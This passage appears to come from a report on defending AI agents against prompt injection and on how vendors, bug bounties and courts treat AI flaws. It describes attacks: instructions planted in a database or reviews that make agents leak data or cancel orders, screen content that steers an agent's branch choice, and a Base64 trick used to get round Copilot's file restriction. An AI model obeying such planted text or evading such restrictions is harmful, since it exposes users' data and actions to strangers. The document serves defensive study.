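CaMeL's interpreter, the software that carries out this program, then does the following:

1. It fetches the e-mail and tags it with its source and the people who may read it.
2. It gives the e-mail to the quarantined model, which returns an address. A hidden instruction could make the address wrong, but this model has no tool for sending anything.
3. It stores the address out of the privileged model's sight, with a tag recording that it came from the e-mail.
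4. Before sending the order, it runs a policy that examines the tool call and the tags. The policy can allow an address the manager already trusts, and the software can ask her about any other.

Willison acknowledges that the tags correct a flaw in his Dual LLM pattern. Without them, a fraudster's e-mail could make the quarantined model return the fraudster's address, and the order would have gone there. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states the guarantee that, with tags, changing untrusted data can't affect any value that still counts as trusted.

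CaMeL checks a tool call against its policy only when it reaches that call, so a long task can fail at its last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. This check can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring a security team's approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network.

A design like CaMeL's doesn't check whether text is true. A planted calendar entry can't add a step to the plan, but it can change the schedule that an assistant e-mails to the user's boss, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out. The boss may then miss a meeting, which is a content-level harm. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output as one of three gaps in the design. The others are its trust in the user's first prompt, which may contain text pasted from a stranger, and indirect leaks through channels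 such as timing.

### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, measures how many attacks succeed and how many tasks an agent completes. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking it, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. *AgentSys* (2026) reports almost the same completion rate for CaMeL, and that CaMeL used more tokens than any of the other systems.

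*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) is far more favourable and describes CaMeL's task performance as "comparable". The low figures come from papers that propose rival systems, and SecureClaw's researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues also tested an extended version of CaMeL with five models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). They found that the drop in completed tasks tended to shrink as models improved, and was modest for the strongest. For a good current model, 30% is therefore probably too low an estimate of the completion rate.

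Some of the loss is inherent in the design. An agent that must write its plan before reading anything can't follow a request to "do the tasks on my list". *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies such tasks as the ones most harmed by isolating the planner.

Label checks can also reduce the number of tasks a system completes. *SPA* (2026) tested another system that plans first, which completed 53.0% of tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them. Most check failures occurred because a plan passed untrusted text to a tool that required trusted input. The checks reduced the number of successful attacks from four out of 949 to zero. That seems a small gain for so many lost tasks, but all four attacks were in the banking tasks, and a real attacker could concentrate on whatever had worked.

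This protection also costs money. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies labels to agents that operate a web browser, estimates $0.37 to $1.42 per task depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without protection.

An attacker can still influence an agent that follows a fixed plan if the plan contains branches, such as one for an invoice that is due and another for one already paid. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows that deceptive content on a screen can lead an agent to take the branch the attacker prefers without giving it any new instruction.

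CaMeL's protection can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked an orchestrator, an agent that delegates to others, to send a coworker a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' data from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction to e-mail it to an outside address. The orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent both the Slack message and the e-mail.

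The orchestrator mixed untrusted text with instructions, as the programmer does when pasting a kettle summary into a query. The extended version of CaMeL sends the two through separate channels, much as a parameterised query does. In the researchers' benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with the extended version.

### FIDES

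*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which also uses labels and a quarantined model, but whose planning model decides one step at a time. FIDES hides text from the planning model only when reading it would lower the conversation's trust label. The planning model can request the hidden text, but the software then restricts the actions it may take.

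The assistant can also ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about the text. A policy may then allow the assistant to act on the answer, because a "yes" or "no" can't contain an attacker's instructions. For example, a shopper could ask the assistant to cancel her kettle order if any review mentions a recall. A false review could still produce a wrong "yes" and get the order cancelled, but it couldn't make the assistant do anything else.

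Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

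FIDES completed about half the tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's completion rate in the travel setting from 41% to 68%.

Of the attacks tested, 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its checks turned off and none with them on. These counts exclude cases the researchers judged not to be real successes, including attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking confidential data. The zero therefore applies only to application-level risk, since the altered text could still mislead a reader.

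Trusted data doesn't guarantee a sound decision either. One banking task told the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the description of a large payment as untrusted, so the model judged the payment by its amount, decided it was suspicious and changed the password without breaking any policy.

### Better models and tired users

If newer models become better at resisting prompt injection, both risks will fall, because fewer outputs will contain what an attacker wanted. But Peters-Gill and colleagues still measured a 12.9% attack success rate without CaMeL in 2026, and even a rate of 0.1% would give an attacker a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts.

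Asking the user to approve risky actions has a different weakness, because people who see too many requests may start approving them without reading them. Willison thinks this can happen to anyone, and mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack when he was jet-lagged.

Labels can reduce how often an agent asks the user for approval. GitHub's Copilot Chat can read files without asking but needs approval for other tool calls, whereas an agent with labels has to ask only when an action would break a policy. With o3-mini, Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that different agents needed for the AgentDojo tasks they completed. An ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48, the same agent with label checks needed 32, and FIDES needed 19. Their completion rates were similar.

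When nobody was available to approve anything, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. Prudentia, a newer design that gives the planning model information about the labels and policies, completed 59.1%. An agent with label checks therefore completes more tasks than one that must always ask for approval, though fewer than one that may do anything.

Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of text instead of each action that follows from it. If an e-mail lists ten tasks, the user approves the e-mail once and the agent does all ten. This spares the user nine requests but makes the one approval riskier, because the agent would also do an eleventh task hidden in the e-mail.

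The wording of a confirmation request matters as much as the number of requests. If the shop's request repeats a reviewer's claim that the maker has recalled the kettle, a shopper may read every word, believe it and cancel her order. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that confirmation requests should use the labels, which an attacker can't alter, to show where the information came from. The shopper would then at least know that the recall claim came from a stranger's review.

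## Who fixes and who answers for each kind of risk

Someone who discovers that a stranger's review can make the shop's assistant leak a customer's address will usually want to tell whoever can stop it. Many software companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, through schemes called bug bounties, and others accept reports without paying. They generally ask for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and gives the company time to fix it before publishing the details. Microsoft also uses this process for its AI products, and cites the flaw behind the EchoLeak attack on Copilot as an example of one it has fixed.

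Companies designed these schemes for flaws in code, and have since had to decide how to handle reports that a chatbot wrote something false, cruel or dangerous.

### What each company counts as a flaw

Microsoft rates the severity of a prompt injection by what the attacker gains. A flaw that lets the attacker take another user's data or act with that user's permissions is "Critical" if the user doesn't have to do anything and "Important" if the user has to click. For some leaks, severity depends on how secret the data is. Reconstructing confidential records from training data is "Important", while reconstructing public ones is "Low".

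Microsoft marks content issues as in or out of scope for investigation but doesn't rate their severity. It considers how detailed the response was, whether the information was already available and how the user interacted with the system. Its 11 categories of content issues include self-harm, hate speech, unfair treatment and inappropriate language. A reply that encourages suicide could therefore get the same mark as one that contains a swear word, although Microsoft presumably doesn't treat them as equally urgent.

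Microsoft's category for false information covers content created "with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding". It wouldn't cover a model's mistaken claim that a kettle is safe to leave on with no water in it. Microsoft says, though, that its list is incomplete and may change.

Red Hat, a software company that supplies AI models to businesses, is stricter. It counts a weakness as a security vulnerability if someone can exploit it to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. It treats unexpected behaviour as an "AI safety" issue, not a vulnerability, if the behaviour does no such damage and falls outside the model's documented purpose. It links AI safety with harmful content.

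Red Hat can still attribute wrong output to a vulnerability if an attacker caused it by tampering with the model. Its Low rating covers attacks that poison a model through further training to make it generate wrong or malicious data. The same false sentence could therefore result from a vulnerability if the model was poisoned, or from a safety issue if it wasn't.

GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, pays nothing for a report that only shows untrusted text influencing its coding assistant's output. The person reporting has to demonstrate a concrete effect, such as access to another customer's code or an action taken without a required confirmation. GitHub also excludes insecure code that the assistant suggests, though it accepts reports of bad patterns at a separate address.

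Under GitHub's rules, the user is responsible for a change once she approves it: "Copilot proposes; you decide." This is reasonable if she understood the change, but less convincing if she barely read the code, or if a stranger's text shaped both the change and the explanation she relied on.

### Google's and OpenAI's newer programmes

Google launched a bug bounty for its AI products in October 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that the bounty rewards reports of both security flaws and abuse, and that people should report content problems through each product's feedback function. That function records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

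SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. The exclusion is too broad for prompt injections. The same article says Google pays for attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information without the victim's approval, and indirect prompt injection is an obvious way to do either. The exclusion makes more sense for people who inject instructions into their own conversation and get a strange answer.

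The largest reward SecurityWeek lists is $20,000, for changing a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Gemini. Leaking sensitive data from the same product earns up to $15,000. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* also lists "context manipulation", which means making lasting changes to a victim's AI environment with little action by the victim. This could cover planting a false claim in an assistant's memory, even if the only later harm is that the victim believes it.

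According to SecurityWeek, Google's phishing category covers only convincing attacks in which HTML stays on a Google-branded page, reaches other users and carries no warning that a user supplied it. A request in a chat for the reader to confirm her password at some address would probably not qualify.

OpenAI launched a separate Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for abuse and safety risks that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. According to OpenAI (2026), the programme covers attacker text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak the victim's data or do something harmful. Microsoft would give such a flaw a security rating. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, so a report sent to the wrong programme shouldn't be lost.

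OpenAI's threshold requires the hijacking to work at least 50% of the time, which makes reports easier to check. If an attack works half the time, five independent tries have a 97% chance of showing it at least once, whereas an attack that works 1% of the time would need 299 tries for a 95% chance. But an attack that works on 10% of assistants falls well below the threshold, and an attacker who e-mailed it to 500 people would still get data from about 50 of them.

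OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, but the company runs private programmes for those involving particular dangers, such as biological weapons. It may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". If a chatbot gradually comes to agree with a user's delusion, that flaw may lead directly to harm but have no such steps.

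These rules would sort three possible reports as follows:

| Report | Microsoft | Red Hat | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's e-mail makes an assistant send out a user's files without a click | Critical | Critical | Eligible for a reward | Safety programme, if it works at least half the time |
| A user's jailbreak produces rude language | In or out of scope, no severity | Not a vulnerability | In-product feedback | Out of scope |
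| A chatbot makes a dangerous mistake that nobody planted | In or out of scope, no severity | Not a vulnerability | In-product feedback | Case by case, if there is a discrete fix |

### What 264 vendors accept

Most AI companies say much less about which reports they accept. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting rules of 264 AI vendors from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors. Only 48 mentioned AI flaws, and some did so to exclude them.

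The researchers then counted how often policies explicitly put each type of flaw in or out of scope. These are some of the results:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
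| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors agree most about reports that identify something the attacker had no permission to access. They agree least about harmful or insecure output, and mostly reject reports of jailbreaking or hallucination. This pattern roughly matches the distinction between application-level and content-level risk, but the counts are small, and Piao and colleagues give slightly different percentages for some rows in different parts of their paper.

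The row for harmful or insecure output combines both kinds of risk, so it can't show how vendors treat either one. Priceline, a travel company, refers to "harmful, inappropriate, or misleading responses", which are content-level problems. Glean, which makes workplace search software, accepts reports of "insecure output handling", which is an application-level problem. If all ten acceptances were for insecure handling and all twelve exclusions were for harmful content, the row would have the same totals as if vendors had decided at random.

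A vendor may also fix flaws that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had no rules about AI flaws but fixed one that let a prompt injection run code. The study ends in August 2025, before Google and OpenAI started their new programmes. At that time, OpenAI sent AI issues to a separate channel without offering rewards.

Piao and colleagues recorded the reasons vendors gave in their policies for excluding certain types of AI flaw. Eight vendors cited too little demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the result was hard to reproduce, and four considered the risk low. Only two said they couldn't patch the problem, although that reason is prominent in debates about AI flaws, partly because OpenAI has used it.

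Reward size doesn't explain much of the difference either. Of 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

### What people report and what happens

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these vendors, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. By their count, 26% of the incidents involved discrimination and toxicity and 15% involved misinformation. The total is 41%, which is less than half, although they conclude that most public incidents concern content safety.

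The paper also gives 47% for toxic content and false or misleading information. These categories are narrower than the two that add up to 41%, so the figures are hard to reconcile. Security weaknesses and a lack of capability or robustness together account for 29% of incidents, and compromised privacy for 11%.

The database can't show which kind of risk is more common, because someone has to notice an incident and report it before it is counted:

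recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that people notice and report

Suppose there are 1,000 data leaks and 200 harmful false answers in a year. If people report 1% of the leaks and 50% of the false answers, the database gains 10 leaks and 100 false answers. False answers would then seem ten times as common as leaks, although there were five times as many leaks.

Those shares are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a gap in this direction. Journalists and members of the public supply most of the entries. Readers can see a false claim about a politician, and it makes a good news story, but a victim may never notice that a browser sent the name of her town to a stranger. Piao and colleagues point out that companies may also fix security flaws quietly.

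Even if every incident were reported, the counts would be hard to compare, because a single entry might describe one insult or a leak that affected a million people. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what troubles the public than of how much harm each kind of risk causes. It still suggests that bug bounties leave out much of what the public complains about, since only about 5% of the vendors accept reports about content safety.

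### John Russell's reports about Copilot

Two people can agree on what an assistant did but disagree on whether it was a vulnerability, as happened in a January 2026 dispute over Microsoft's Copilot. John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, said he had found four security issues in Copilot. According to the security company TecnetOne, he could use direct and indirect prompt injection to reveal the system prompt, get around a file-type restriction, and run commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

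The file restriction attracted the most attention. Copilot refused certain types of file, but Russell could encode one in Base64, upload it as text and have it rebuilt inside the session. Microsoft decided that none of his reports qualified. Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026), relaying a BleepingComputer report, lists grounds on which Microsoft rules such reports out of scope: no one has crossed a security boundary, the effects stay within the finder's own environment, or the information revealed is low-privilege and doesn't amount to a vulnerability.

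Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs. That is good evidence that language models don't all have to accept them, but it doesn't show that Copilot gave him something he wasn't permitted to have. A company's input checks can be looser than a competitor's without being a security vulnerability.

His reports look different when taken one at a time:

- Microsoft's published rules say that extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability. This is sensible for a prompt that only sets the assistant's tone, but a developer who put a password in one would have exposed the password.
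- Running commands in an isolated environment may be what the environment is for. Reaching another customer's data from inside it would be a vulnerability.
- The importance of the file restriction depends on its purpose. If it only keeps out files that Copilot reads badly, getting around it harms nobody. If another part of the system relies on it to keep dangerous files away, Russell found a gap in a real defence.

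Microsoft's position is therefore stronger on the evidence that Russell's critics and supporters discussed, because none of it involved a second person's data. Indirect injection could most easily change that. TecnetOne mentions another expert's case, in which hidden text in a Word document made Copilot behave erratically and crash. If one employee can stop another from using Copilot by sending her such a document, the effect extends beyond the sender's session. The harm may be minor, but the sender had no permission to block her access.

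### The case for a separate process

A security engineer can often fix an application-level flaw with one change. If an apostrophe breaks the stock query, the shop's programmer can parameterise the query, test it and close the report. If someone reports that the assistant said it was safe to leave an empty kettle on, the developer has no single line of code to correct. The developer could block that sentence, but the model might express the same false claim in other words or make a similar one about a toaster.

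One report also doesn't show how often the problem occurs. If an assistant gives dangerous advice in one summary out of 200, a tester who reads 20 summaries has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A developer needs many reports, preferably with the model version attached, to tell whether a new version is better. This is the best reason for Google to use in-product feedback, and it applies even if Google takes content harm as seriously as stolen data.

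Companies also point out that many jailbreaks affect only the user's own session. Piao and colleagues report that Google gave this reason for excluding them and added that preventing them entirely may be infeasible. Microsoft likewise says that prompt injections typically earn no bounty if they have no security impact on anyone but the attacker.

This is a good reason not to call such a jailbreak a security vulnerability, but it doesn't mean the harm is small. A suicidal user whom the model encourages to die is harmed entirely within her own session. In a case of misuse, the session contains only the instructions, and the victim is someone outside it.

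Some exclusions depend instead on what the user could already do. In its earlier rules, Google (2023) put a harmful answer out of scope if the same answer was available online. The rule is a rough test of uplift, but it works less well for self-harm, because a chatbot that recommends a dangerous act to a distressed person may affect her more than a web page she would have to search for.

### The case against it

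The main objection is that victims care about what happened to them, not how it happened. Piao and colleagues illustrate this view with a data leak, where a command that reveals private data is a vulnerability whether it got there through SQL injection or prompt injection. On this view, a company doesn't need special rules for AI flaws, because its existing rules cover stolen data, unauthorised actions and broken services.

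That argument supports treating prompt injection as a security matter when it has such effects. It doesn't support treating a false medical answer the same way, because no older kind of software flaw has that effect. Piao and colleagues compare a language model to a spell-checker, which nobody expects to stop correcting the grammar of an abusive letter, but people expect more of a chatbot because it writes the letter.

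A more practical objection is that a report may not reach a team that can fix the problem. Suppose a security researcher finds that reviews planted by a rival make a shop's assistant disparage a good kettle. Under rules like GitHub's, she would get no reward, because she has shown only that untrusted text can influence output. Under rules like Google's, she might have to use in-product feedback, where her report would be mixed with complaints about ordinary mistakes. The safety team can do little about the reviews if the shop's software pastes them into the prompt, and the security team may never see the report.

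Shoppers can't easily fill this gap, because in-product feedback depends on somebody noticing a bad answer, and a shopper who believes the false summary has no reason to complain. People who know how the attack works are most likely to report it, and a reporting scheme that turns them away loses their evidence.

Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track safety problems through a dedicated channel and share data so that outside researchers can study the harm, though they don't conclude that vendors should pay for every content report. Combining these measures with OpenAI's practice of passing reports between teams seems the better arrangement, because different people can make different fixes without the finder having to know in advance who they are.

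### What falls to the developer and what to the builder

The company that trained a model and the company that built an application on it are often different. The developer controls the training and usually some filters. The builder controls the system prompt, retrieved documents, tools, permissions and sinks. For most faults, this settles who can make the most useful repair:

| Fault | Model developer | Application builder |
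|---|---|---|
| An apostrophe breaks the stock query | Can do nothing reliable | Parameterises the query |
| A model agrees with a user's delusion | Retrains the model and tests long conversations | Adds a filter and a route to human help |
| A review gets an order cancelled | Makes the model less likely to follow such text | Restricts the cancellation tool or asks the shopper |
| A summary describes the wrong kettle | Can do little if the summary matches its input | Fixes the search that fetched the reviews |
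| A model invents a package name | Trains and tests it to do so less often | Allows installation only from an approved list |

A builder can choose another model or add a filter, but can't usually retrain the one it rents. The developer can't inspect every database that will receive the model's output. So the developer tends to be responsible for content-level risks and the builder for application-level risks, with exceptions such as the summary of the wrong kettle.

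Outsiders can't always tell which company is at fault. Microsoft asks people to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI, and GitHub sends reports about some Copilot features to Microsoft. Someone who finds a problem could try the same prompt on the model without the application. If the bad output still appears, the model is at least part of the cause. But many applications don't disclose which model they use.

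Piao and colleagues suggest that builders should either forward such reports to the model's developer or name the AI services they depend on. In their study, 48% of model providers addressed AI flaws in their policies, compared with 17% of other AI vendors, so a small application company may well have no process for handling a report it receives.

### What European law requires

Bug bounty rules are voluntary, and a company that declines to pay for a report can still owe compensation to someone its product hurts. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

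The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to psychological health. It also covers property damage and data loss, with exceptions for professional use. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim merely because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

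Both kinds of risk can therefore lead to liability, but the directive excludes some harms of each kind. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so an investor who loses money on a chatbot's advice would have to claim under another law. It also doesn't cover a breach of privacy alone, so the shopper whose town is leaked through an image link would have to rely on data protection law.

Claims for content-level harm face a further difficulty because the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, say that information is not a product and that liability shouldn't extend to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive in *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021). A reader had hurt herself by following a newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held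 that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

A chatbot's maker could argue that a wrong answer is information, like the column. The injured user could reply that the defect is in the software that produced the answer, for instance because it keeps encouraging self-harm after clear signs of distress. The second argument seems stronger when the complaint is about how the system behaves across many conversations than when it is about one mistaken fact. The directive doesn't explicitly settle the point.

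The directive also covers how liability is divided between developer and builder. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. If both are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either, without having to work out which of them should bear the final cost.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, deals only with security. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices have had to report any vulnerability in their products that they know a malicious actor is exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines.

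A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger this duty by itself, so a flaw like EchoLeak would need to be reported only if someone had used it in an attack. A false or cruel answer doesn't trigger the duty either, however many people it harms. The act covers an installed application and the remote services it needs to work, but not every website, so it may not cover the shop's online assistant.

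### Two lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

American courts have had to consider content-level harm under older rules. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, accusing it of supplying components of the app.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. This resembles the European distinction between software and information, and it is just as hard to say which category a harmful reply belongs in. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed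 in principle to settle, so the case is unlikely to produce a verdict on that question.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son, that its design was defective, and that its warnings were inadequate. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It argued that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

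OpenAI's defence in *Raine* relies partly on the user's own conduct, as does GitHub's rule about approved changes. That argument fits a programmer who accepts bad code better than a teenager in distress, whose attempts to get around a safeguard may be a sign that he needs it. OpenAI also developed the model and built the application, so it can't pass the responsibility to another company.
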